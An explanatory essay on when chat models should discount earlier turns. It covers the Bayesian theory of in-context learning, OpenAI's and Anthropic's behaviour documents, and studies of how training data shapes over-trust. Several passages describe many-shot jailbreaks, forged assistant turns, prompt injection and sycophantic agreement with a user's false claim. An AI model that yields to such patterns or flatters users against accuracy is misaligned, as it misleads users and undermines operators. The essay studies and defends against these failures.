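# Teaching language models when to disregard earlier conversation

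## How a model uses earlier turns, and when it should discount them

A chat model is a language model trained to hold conversations, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To reply, the model takes in the whole conversation so far and predicts, piece by piece, what the assistant would write next. Each message from the user or the assistant is a turn, and everything before the current user message, including the model's own replies, is the history. Usually the model should use the history, so that users don't have to explain a problem twice. But the history may also contain a user's false claim, a mistake by the model, instructions for a task that has ended, or a forged message. To reply well, the model then has to discount that part of the history, which means giving it less weight or none.

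Suppose a user who is measuring heaps of sand starts by asking for all volumes in litres. In their second message, they say that the volume of a cone is half its base area times its height. The correct fraction is a third, but the model accepts the formula and uses it to calculate the volume of a heap. In their fifth message, the user changes the subject to a packing list for a camping trip. In their eighth, they ask how much gravel is in a conical pile with a base of 10 square metres and a height of 3 metres. The correct answer is 10,000 litres, but the user's formula gives 15,000.

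### One text with role markers

Before each reply, software joins the messages into one long text. Markers in the text separate the messages and give each a role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user", "assistant", and in many products "tool", for the output of programs such as a search engine. In the open Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, used for their experiments, a header with the name of the role opens each message and a special marker closes it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. If h is the history together with the current message, and the reply consists of tokens r₁ to rₙ, then

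P(reply | h) = P(r₁ | h) × P(r₂ | h, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | h, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on all of h, so at turn 8 the model receives the wrong formula and its own worked answer as input in the same way as the question about gravel.

The model can tell who wrote each message only from the role markers, which the application sets, and from the wording. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, notes that developers can send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced (OpenAI, 2025). The model also doesn't always receive the full conversation. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to process, the software keeps only the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts are gone.

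Older dialogue systems, the kind that booked restaurants and trains, kept an explicit table of what the user currently wanted and updated it before each action, so that a new departure time replaced the old one. A general-purpose chat model has no such table. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined eight models on dialogues of this type and found that earlier information accumulates. In 304 cases where a user changed a value, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity at the place of the original mention could still identify the old value 87 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is partly because the architecture doesn't let later words alter what the network has computed at earlier positions, so the model has to work out which value applies when it acts. A correction weakens the old value's influence but does not remove it. When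 Dokme and Heck blocked access to a mention that the user had since replaced, the model's preference between the two values still shifted, on average a little under half as much as when the mention was still valid.

### What training teaches about the history

A model can pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will supply the French. The pattern can also be arbitrary. In one test, Ackerman and Panickssery showed a model strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "evens" and "odds", with no instructions. The model performed better with more examples, up to a point.

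Other abilities come from changes to the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example inputs paired with the replies they want, and adjust the weights to make those replies more probable. Each reply is conditioned on the history in its example, h in the formula above, so the model learns how a good reply depends on what came before it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, and developers adjust the weights to favour those that score well. The scores can come from people, another model or an automatic check such as running the code.

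Both methods also teach the model what to expect from each role. In standard practice, as Ackerman and Panickssery describe it, system messages in training are authoritative and never ask for anything bad. User and tool messages come from outside and may contain typos, errors, rudeness or harmful requests. Assistant messages are mostly text like the model's own, helpful and within its limits, and they are what training optimises. This account is general background and doesn't include measurements of any company's data. If it is roughly right, training seldom includes a badly wrong assistant turn that the next assistant turn should retract.

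A model trained only on coherent conversations, where each reply builds on sound earlier ones, might learn to rely on its own earlier replies whether or not they are correct. Training would not correct this habit, because relying on the history works in such data. But coherent data is only one possible cause. In-context learning would push a model to continue its earlier mistakes in any case, and a model rewarded for pleasing users might go along with a wrong formula for that reason alone.

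### Five reasons to discount

Earlier content can deserve less weight because it is wrong, superseded by something later, irrelevant to a new task, forged, or part of a harmful pattern that the model should not continue. For each of these reasons, there is a similar case in which the model must still follow the earlier conversation.

| Reason to discount | Example | Similar case where the history binds |
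|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The user states that a cone's volume is half its base area times its height. | The user and the model agree on a game in which "yes" means "no". |
| Superseded | The user asks for a table for four, then changes it to six. | The user asks for litres at the start and never mentions units again. |
| Irrelevant to the new task | After an hour of terse debugging, the user asks for a letter of condolence. | The user mentions a nut allergy while planning a trip, and later asks for a cake recipe. |
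| Forged | A pasted text, laid out like an earlier assistant reply, promises the user a refund. | A developer writes sample assistant replies to fix the format of later ones. |
| Harmful as a pattern | The history shows an assistant answering dozens of dangerous questions, and one more follows. | The history shows dozens of English words with French translations, and one more English word follows. |

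No single feature of the text separates the second column from the third. Age does not, because the request for litres is older than the wrong formula and still holds. A change of topic is no better guide: the allergy matters in a conversation about cake precisely because it survives the change. Even literal truth fails in the game, where the user has stipulated something that both sides know to be false outside it. (The cone formula would bind too if the user had introduced it as a rule of some invented geometry.)

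I think most people who build on these models would agree that forged turns are the most awkward case, because the developer's sample replies are also turns that the model never wrote.

The difference is the authority of the person who put them there. A developer is allowed to shape the conversation in this way, but a stranger whose text arrives in a pasted document is not. Researchers call it role confusion when a model mistakes one author's text for another's. In the last row, both sides rely on the model's ability to learn from examples, so a model that stopped doing so altogether would be safer with the dangerous questions but useless for the translations.

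### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand what people intend in situations their instructions do not cover. A new part of the Spec deals with context. Its central rule, quoted in Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), is that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using context against the risk that it is out of date, open to misreading or meant for a different audience. A one-off request does not become a lasting preference unless the user makes it one. Preferences the model has inferred may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Where matters are unclear, sensitive or costly,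 the model should state its assumption or ask, as when an agent that pays bills automatically finds that the bank details have changed.

OpenAI resolves conflicts between instructions with a ranking it calls the chain of command. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this ranking "fundamentally unchanged". In the October 2025 wording, OpenAI puts its own fixed rules at the top, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and then weak defaults. A developer message outweighs a conflicting user message even if the user's came later. An earlier instruction lapses if a later one of the same rank contradicts it, overrides it or "otherwise makes it irrelevant".

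That version has a separate rule for changes of subject. If the model cannot tell a follow-up question from a new topic, it should "err on the side of assuming that the earlier context is still relevant", taking into account common-sense cues such as the time between messages. There is a case for favoring earlier context, since a user can easily tell a model to ignore the old topic but may not notice that it has disregarded an allergy mentioned earlier.

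OpenAI gives no authority to assistant messages, tool output, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text, which sit at the bottom of its ranking. The model should follow instructions in such material only if a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it. The rule guards against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the model obeys them as if they came from its user or operator. The rule also means that lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", should not change how the model interprets higher-ranking principles, so a series of harmful assistant replies in the history does not justify another.

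But a chain of command ranks instructions, and the cone formula is a claim. A user can outrank a tool and still be wrong about geometry. OpenAI handles claims separately. An update to the Spec on 18 August clarified how assistants should treat "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). How far a model should believe its own earlier calculation is also a separate question from whether it should obey it. The Spec's examples may not help much with hard cases like these. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have "overdetermined answers", and the changed bank details fit the complaint, since hardly anyone would want the agent to pay without asking.

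Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on ranked rules. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It names three "principals" whose requests Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A web page or a tool's output is not a principal. Anthropic may also issue more specific guidelines, for instance on tool integrations and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse).

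Both companies present these documents as targets. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Neither document can therefore show how well a given model discounts earlier turns.

### Over-trust and over-discounting

Over-trust is letting earlier turns influence a reply more than their reliability or relevance warrants. Over-discounting is ignoring earlier turns that are correct, relevant or binding. At turn 8, a reply of 15,000 litres shows over-trust because it still uses the wrong formula. A reply of 10 cubic metres shows over-discounting because it gives the right volume but ignores the user's request for litres. A model that discarded everything before turn 5 would give the second reply, and a test that checked only the formula would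 pass it.

In the best reply, the model gives 10,000 litres and adds that the formula from turn 2 was wrong. If it silently ignored the formula, the user wouldn't know that their figure for the sand heap is 50% too large.

An evaluator can distinguish over-trust from inability by asking the same model the gravel question in a fresh conversation, with the measurements and the request for litres but without the earlier turns. The model's performance there is the no-history baseline. If the model answers 10,000 litres in the fresh conversation and 15,000 after the long one, the earlier turns caused the error. If it answers 15,000 both times, it cannot calculate the volume of a cone, and training it in when to disregard a user would not help.

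## Theory: how evidence in the conversation adds up

How much weight the cone formula deserves at turn 8 depends on the evidence for and against it in the rest of the conversation. One theory of in-context learning describes how this evidence adds up by treating the model as a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. In this theory, training sets the prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence comes in. The reasoner then revises the prior according to how much more likely the evidence in the conversation would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

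### Posterior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put the theory into a formula and tested it on real models. They consider a pattern c that the assistant might be following, such as answering as a narcissist would, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. If x is the conversation so far, then

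P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of c after the evidence. On the right are the prior odds and the Bayes factor, which measures how much better c explains the conversation than c′ does. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

Each piece of evidence now adds to a running total or subtracts from it. A total of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so 0 corresponds to 50%, +3 to about 95% and −3 to about 5%. The formula is useful as long as the network's replies change as if it computed this sum, even if it doesn't.

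### Why behaviour can flip at a threshold

Suppose the history contains N examples that all fit pattern c. If each example counted equally, the log Bayes factor would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work on many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the input with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, found slower growth that follows a power law.

To allow for this, Bigelow and colleagues adapt a derivation from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They assume that the model's surprise at the nth example, above a floor that never goes away, shrinks as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Added up over N examples, this comes to roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Dividing by N, the total if every example counted in full, gives a discount of γN^(−α) per example. With b for the log prior odds, the formula becomes

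log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

For an unlikely pattern, b is negative, and the probability reaches 50% when the two terms cancel, at N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With the invented values b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the probability of the pattern is 2% after one example, 12% after four, 50% after nine, 88% after sixteen and 98% after twenty-five. Each example adds less to the log-odds than the one before, but the probability still rises quickly in the middle of its range, because the same change in log-odds shifts it much more there than near 0 or 1. The model would look almost immune to a tester who stopped after one or two examples.

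Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The history held up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether the assistant would say a certain thing, and the assistant answered yes or no as a particular personality would. The personalities included psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic ones, and two forms of moral nihilism. The researchers measured how likely the model was to answer one more question as that personality would. They also varied the prior by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity to push it towards or away from the personality. In the formula, steering adds a constant to b, so a push towards the personality should make the flip happen after fewer exchanges.

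With four numbers fitted for each personality, the formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. For the point where the behaviour flips, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.97, compared with 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 in Gemma 2 9B, two other small models. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personalities after only a few examples, and for a task in which the examples swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

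The test was easier than it appears from these figures. The researchers held out some steering strengths but no history lengths, so the data they fitted included every length up to 128. They also fitted the formula to averages over 100 random histories, and it may predict a single conversation much less accurately. Every example in a history pointed the same way, but a real user may say one thing at turn 2 and the opposite at turn 5.

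### Five mentions of one wrong formula

The formula above counts examples regardless of their source. For claims, the source can determine the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns prior log-odds of −6 to the user's cone formula being right, a probability of about 0.25%. Suppose also that each mention adds 1.5, which means the mention is about four and a half times as likely if the cone formula is right as if it is wrong. The user states the formula and repeats it twice, and the model uses it in two worked answers, for a total of five mentions.

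If the five mentions were independent, they would bring the total log-odds to −6 + 5 × 1.5 = +1.5, a probability of about 82%. But all five trace back to one user. If the four later mentions add only 0.3 each, the total is −6 + 1.5 + 4 × 0.3 = −3.3, and the probability stays under 4%.

| Mentions so far | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all but the first are repeats |
|---|---|---|
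| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 82% | 3.6% |

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, a philosophical paper on agreement between partly reliable sources, defines independence strictly. Each source's report must depend only on the fact it is about, not on other facts or other sources' reports. The user's second and third statements fail this test because they follow from the first. The model's worked answers fail it too, since the model used the formula only because the user had supplied it.

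Ideal discounting then means counting each item for what it adds to the items before it. If c now stands for "the formula is right", the weight of item i is

log [ P(xᵢ | c, earlier items) / P(xᵢ | c′, earlier items) ]

Someone who has stated a formula once will probably repeat it whether or not it is right. The likelihood ratio for a repeat is therefore close to 1 and its logarithm close to 0, so the repeat adds almost no evidence that the formula is right. Under the same analysis, the user's request for litres is still strong evidence, because the hypothesis there is about what the user wants, and one statement from the user is nearly conclusive about that.

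The model's own earlier answers are a special case. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that a Bayesian's forecast should not change, on average, after it reads samples it generated itself. Everything that went into those samples was already available to it. A real model has limited time to compute, so reusing a careful calculation from turn 3 may be better than redoing it at turn 8 and making a mistake. But that calculation adds no evidence that the formula it started from is correct. Agreement between several answers can mislead in the same way. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) treats answers as correlated if they branch from shared reasoning.

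A repeated report can still add evidence. If someone reads a thermometer three times, a fault in the thermometer affects all three readings, but the reading errors are separate, so the later readings help reduce their effect. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact value of such repeats in a simple case. Two sources each form a view of a hidden yes-or-no fact and send three reports of that view, and any single report is right 65% of the time. The paper varies the correlation between the errors in one source's reports. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one at 1.

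These values also imply a ceiling. At a correlation of 0.3 the source's own view is wrong a quarter of the time, and no number of reports can reveal more than that view. Endless agreement from the source is therefore worth less than 1.8 independent reports. The power law has no such ceiling, because γN^(1−α) grows without limit. A model that applied it to one user's repetitions would give in eventually, however low its prior, if the user kept going. (The flat 0.3 in the worked example has the same flaw, and would carry the wrong formula to even odds at the sixteenth mention.)

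### Where language models depart from the theory

Researchers have found three kinds of evidence against the claim that language models weigh evidence as a Bayesian would. The order of independent pieces of evidence can change a model's final answer. The prior can count for more or less than its full value. A model's predictions can also shift, on average, after it reads its own output.

Falck and colleagues tested how a model's own output affects its later predictions, using models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. In one experiment they showed a model 50 results resembling flips of a biased coin and let it generate more. Over 25 further results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but over 100 they drifted out of it more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, most drifted even on short runs. These models are old, but the failure matters for long conversations because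 text with no new information moved the later predictions.

The order of evidence also matters. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that in simulated trials, the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) measure the prior most directly, in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They asked open models to work out sums such as 4 × 28 + 15 and recorded the probability each model assigned to various answers. Then they added a message proposing a wrong answer, such as a calculator's report of 137 instead of 127, and measured again. A Bayesian would give the initial log-odds between two answers a weight of 1 and add the message's contribution. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. It was lower when the wrong answer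 came from a tool than when it came from a user.

At a weight of 0.5, the invented prior of −6 shrinks to −3, and one mention of the cone formula brings the total to −1.5. A Bayesian would need three independent mentions to reach the same total. Bigelow and colleagues could not have detected this underweighting, because they estimated b from the same behaviour they were trying to explain. A model that gives its prior half weight still produces an S-shaped curve, only with a different b. Their result supports the curve's shape and threshold much better than it supports the idea that models weigh evidence correctly.

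Models handled repeated messages better in Kawada and Kellis's tests, where an identical second message had much less effect than a different message proposing the same answer. But the models also discounted the different message somewhat, whereas a Bayesian would count independent sources in full. They gave later messages more weight than earlier ones.

A model may have particular trouble rejecting a mistake it has already made. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time when a message proposed it, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6% of the time. A Bayesian would also find a plausible error more persuasive than an implausible one, but would not ignore its own check. On logic puzzles, Qwen3 32B rejected all the faulty solutions when asked to check them, yet in separate trials it gave those same solutions as answers after a message proposed them.

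In longer exchanges, models make errors in how far they update on each piece of evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 coin flips, one per message, and compared their predictions with the correct estimate, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models also gave visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in a single prompt, without the model's own replies in between. In simulated discussions of social conflicts, models favoured the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only observed the same evidence.

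*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount early in a repeated game and by too little later. This seems to conflict with Kawada and Kellis's finding that later messages get extra weight, but their tests of order used only two messages. Perhaps models give the latest message extra weight in a short exchange and stop doing so as the history grows.

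Models also have trouble judging how good the evidence is. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was, and that irrelevant evidence tended to lower that confidence.

Some departures may make sense given how developers train models. Wurgaft and colleagues explain in-context learning in small networks as a rational adaptation to training data under limits on complexity. One could similarly argue that it is rational for a model rewarded for immediate help to guess what most users mean and act on that guess.

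The strongest recent models can weigh correlated reports almost perfectly if they are told how reliable and how correlated the reports are. When Shao and colleagues stated both in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave three agreeing reports from one source almost exactly the right weight at each correlation between 0 and 1. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three perfectly correlated reports a weight of about 2.9, when the correct weight was 1. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its prior and gave three agreeing reports a weight of 0.67, when the correct weight was 1.70. In a conversation nobody states the correlation, so a model would first have to notice that repeated mentions share one origin.

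To keep models from counting a source more than once, Shao and colleagues instructed them to use only the earliest report from each source. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were perfectly correlated and hurt it when their errors were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and with independent errors their answers moved further from the correct probability because they ignored reports that added information.

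## Studies of training data: does coherent data teach over-trust?

Under Bayes' rule, how much to trust a source depends on how often it is right. A language model can learn how often conversation histories are right only from its training data, so developers who keep only coherent conversations may be teaching their models to trust those histories too much.

### The curation hypothesis

If the history in every training conversation is correct, relevant to the current message and free of forged turns, a model that always relies on the history gives the same replies during training as one that relies on it only when it is sound. Training therefore doesn't favour the more careful model. If constant reliance is easier to learn, training will tend to produce it, and the model will over-trust bad histories after release.

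A short calculation shows how much difference a few bad histories could make. Let e be the share of training histories that point to a wrong answer, and q the probability that the model's own knowledge gives the right one. If the two kinds of error are independent, then when history and knowledge disagree,

odds that the knowledge is right rather than the history = (q × e) / [(1 − q) × (1 − e)]

With e = 0, the odds in favour of the model's own knowledge are zero however well it knows the subject, so following the history is always the better policy. With e = 1%, the model's knowledge and the history are equally reliable at q = 99%. The odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of its own knowledge for something it gets right 99.9% of the time, and about 5 to 1 in favour of the history for something it gets right 95% of the time. A model that learned this would trust its own knowledge of cones but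 still accept the height the user gives for their gravel heap.

The hypothesis could fail in two places. Real training conversations may not be so clean, and models may not learn what the calculation recommends.

### Selecting coherent conversations

Researchers do filter conversations for coherence. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) write that in collections of conversations, later replies wander from what the user wanted, many conversations end in long stretches of small talk, and some answers have the wrong form, such as general advice when the user needed concrete steps. Their method picks 10,000 conversations from a larger pool, and they tested it on a general pool of 54,456 and a banking customer service pool of 66,948.

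The first stage uses only the user's messages. Software turns each message into a vector, averages the vectors in each conversation and sorts the conversations into 1,000 clusters by similarity. Within each cluster, it repeatedly selects the conversation that best combines being typical of the cluster with being unlike those already selected, until it has kept half of the cluster.

In the second stage, the small open model Qwen3 8B reads what remains. It rates from 0 to 2 whether each answer has the form that the question calls for, and the method drops conversations that average below 1. The model also lists the entities, or things named, in each message. For exchange t, let A(t) be the entities in the current answer, Q(≤t) those in the user's messages so far, and A(<t) those in earlier answers. The entity score is

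ent(t) = |A(t) ∩ Q(≤t)| / |A(t)| + |A(t) \ A(<t)| / |A(t)|

The first term is the share of the answer's entities that the user has mentioned, and the second is the share that did not appear in any earlier answer. An answer without entities scores 0. The method averages the scores over each conversation and keeps the highest-scoring conversations in each cluster.

This score does not measure whether an answer is correct. If the user states the wrong cone formula and the assistant accepts it, naming the cone, its base area and its height for the first time, the answer gets the maximum of 2. If the assistant corrects the user and compares the cone to a cylinder, the answer gets only 1.75, because the user never mentioned a cylinder. So the filter probably makes histories more relevant but not much more correct.

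Li and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. They compared conversations that only their method chose with conversations that only a rival method chose, and had GPT-4o label the main fault in each. Off-topic drift was on average 3.4 percentage points less common in their selection, and unsupported claims were 2.5 points less common. Contradictions were about as common in both sets, which they name as their method's main limitation.

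The gains on ordinary tests were small but consistent. On MT-Eval, a test of multi-turn conversation, a GPT-4o judge scored Llama 3 8B at 8.04 out of 10 before this training, 8.09 after training on the whole general pool, and 8.16 after training on the selection. On TopDial, which uses task-oriented dialogues, training on the whole pool lowered the score from 7.12 to 6.61, while training on the selection left it unchanged. The advantage over rival methods was larger after the tenth turn than in the first three.

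None of these results involves a misleading history. Answers score well on the tests if they fit the conversation and resemble a reference answer, so a model that had become too trusting could still do well. The researchers also reordered parts of the selected conversations. Among those where later turns depended most on earlier ones, a measure of how strongly answers connect to entities mentioned earlier fell from 0.514 to 0.497 when they swapped neighbouring exchanges, and to 0.407 when they shuffled only the questions. But they did not report whether training on the reordered conversations makes a model better at rejecting a false claim. The study also does not cover how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google choose their training conversations.

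### Packing documents together

Before a model learns to hold conversations, it learns during pretraining to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Most documents are shorter than the model's maximum input, so software packs several end to end. The earlier documents then act as a kind of history for the later ones, and researchers can choose whether that history is relevant.

For *In-context Pretraining* (2023), Shi, Min and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on the same 300 billion or so tokens, placing each document next to either closely related documents or random ones. Placing related documents together raised the average reading comprehension score from 37.6 to 43.2. It also made the models follow their input more often when it contradicted what they had learned. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one, the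 models gave the passage's answer 45.8% of the time, up from 39.6%. On MemoTrap, another test of such conflicts, the score rose from 48.4% to 56.2%.

Shi and colleagues count these results as greater faithfulness to the context. That description is right for a user who wants a summary of a document, but a model with the same tendency would also be more likely to accept the cone formula.

In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents in different arrangements. The models trained on randomly packed documents were the worst at predicting new documents, because unrelated neighbours had distracted them during training. If coherent data teaches over-trust, random packing should instead have taught the models to ignore irrelevant text, since the neighbouring documents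 almost never help. Packing related documents together improved prediction, and blocking the model's access to neighbouring documents altogether improved it even more. With the longer of two input lengths, blocking also raised the score on factual questions without any source text from 8.0% to 11.0%.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models can be more robust to irrelevant context when the packed documents are more closely related. That counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which any exposure to useless history teaches a model to discount it. It is weaker evidence about false claims, because a model that sees an unrelated football article before a geometry text gets no practice in rejecting a plausible wrong answer, such as an incorrect volume for a cone. Both studies used older models that are small by current standards, and neither tested conversations.

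### Histories that are always relevant, or never

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) compare relevant and irrelevant material more directly in *Contrast Matters*. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and the parsing of commands. Up to five worked examples preceded each training item. In one version the examples were random, and in another they were the most similar ones available. In a third, some items had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had a single similar example among random ones. The researchers also added a few reworded copies of the current item, with its answer.

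Models trained with random examples learned to ignore examples. Their translations hardly improved when a very similar example was available, and in that case were worse than those of models trained with no examples. Models trained with similar examples made good use of them, but their translations were weaker when nothing similar was available. Models trained with a mix did well at every level of similarity.

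The researchers also tested for blind copying. They scrambled the examples so that each sentence was paired with another sentence's translation, then measured how closely the model's output resembled a mismatched translation. Models trained only on similar examples copied slightly more than the others. Malu and colleagues call the measure a stress test because such scrambled examples would not occur in normal use.

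The result is better evidence for mixing relevant and irrelevant histories than for the danger of copying. It also suggests that if developers filled their training data with useless histories, the model would probably discount earlier conversation too much and ignore, for example, the user's request for litres. However, all the training examples were correct, so the experiment varied relevance but not truth.

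Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, also varied relevance in training, but then tested their models with misleading text. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Eight documents preceded each question, and none, four or all eight came from the question's own field. Training with more relevant documents raised accuracy when the test documents supported the right answer. It lowered accuracy when there were no documents, and made the models more likely to fail when the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers call this pattern context addiction.

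This is what the curation hypothesis would predict, and it held across model sizes and subjects, but not for every kind of task. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained tiny models from scratch on artificial problems, with varying numbers of worked examples. More examples made the models more dependent on them for operations on bits and letters, but not for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and hardly at all for a simple cipher. Their explanation is that a model comes to depend on its input when using the input is easier than learning the rule. If so, coherent conversations would teach over-trust mainly where the answer is easier to find in the history than to work out.

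### What a 1% error rate does

The closest test of the calculation above is in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) invented 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university and subject of study, and trained a small network on descriptions of them. Each document described three people twice, in different words and in shuffled order, so the network could complete a second description either from memory or by looking back at the first. To test the network, the researchers gave it a biography with altered details and asked about that person.

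When the two descriptions always agreed in training (e = 0), the network followed the altered biography, even for people it knew very well. The researchers then randomly replaced details in the earlier description, with a probability of 1%, and left the later one correct. With this training data, the network followed the text at first but shifted to its own memory as that memory improved. Kim and colleagues' explanation is similar to the formula. They say that errors in the text limit how reliable copying can be, so memory becomes the better source once its reliability exceeds that limit.

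The errors also taught the network to discount its input too much. By the end of training, when asked about people who were not in the training data, it often failed to use the biography in its input, even though that was the only possible source. The problem was much smaller when a few people appeared very often in training and most appeared rarely, as happens in real text, because the network still needed its input for the rare ones.

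| Error rate in training | Correct on unknown people, if everyone appeared equally often | Correct on unknown people, if a few were common and most rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

Uneven frequency did not prevent over-trust by itself. Without any errors, the network still mostly followed its input, however confident its memory was.

A second, shorter round of training could strengthen or weaken a network's reliance on its memory. A network that had learned from data with 1% errors relied less on its memory after further training on clean data. One that had learned from clean data relied more on its memory after further training with errors, especially for facts it recalled with high confidence. The first result matters most for the hypothesis, because coherent data weakened a caution that the network had already learned.

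Similar behaviour appears in large models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five of them factual questions and then showed each a sentence that contradicted its answer. All five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, kept their answers more often on well-known facts. Llama 4 Maverick abandoned its answer 84.6% of the time on the most obscure third of the questions and 53.8% on the most popular third. A training set with occasional errors would produce this pattern, but other causes might too, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary how the models were trained.

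### Evidence against the hypothesis

If coherent conversations teach over-trust, then instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies, should make models rely more on the context. Kim and colleagues found this effect in two older open models. When the context contradicted its memory, Pythia 6.9B answered from memory in 87% of cases before instruction tuning and 18% afterwards. For Olmo 7B, the figure fell from 55% to 21%.

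A larger comparison found no such pattern. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Across six kinds of fact, the Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer 12.7 percentage points less often after their later training. In the Ministral 3 family, the instruction-tuned version gave it 20.9 points more often than the untuned version, and the reasoning-tuned version 5.0 points less often.

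Fouilhé and colleagues also found that rewording the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points in the same model. That is larger than the effect of instruction tuning on Pythia, so a before-and-after comparison needs many phrasings to show that a difference comes from the model and not from the wording.

Instruction tuning could reduce reliance on context because most instructions contain everything the model needs. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three common datasets depended on context, and suggests that models therefore learn to give the user's text less weight. Marking the context-dependent examples during fine-tuning improved performance on tasks that need context.

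What the model already knows may matter too. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), earlier work by Goyal and colleagues showed that models come to rely more on memory if much of the fine-tuning data asks for answers they already know. In such examples the history may be sound, but the model doesn't need it. Coherent data could then teach reliance on memory as easily as reliance on the history. The hypothesis therefore also requires the history to be useful, or at least easier to use than what the model knows.

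Relying on the context and following instructions are also separate behaviors. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a given text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. A developer who corrects one kind of reliance on earlier turns may therefore disrupt another.

### Other possible causes

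Human preferences are the main rival explanation for over-trust. If the people whose judgements guide reinforcement learning prefer replies that agree with them, the model will learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that makes its replies less accurate. This could happen even if its training conversations were full of bad histories. None of the studies above varied preference data, so they cannot show how much over-trust comes from it.

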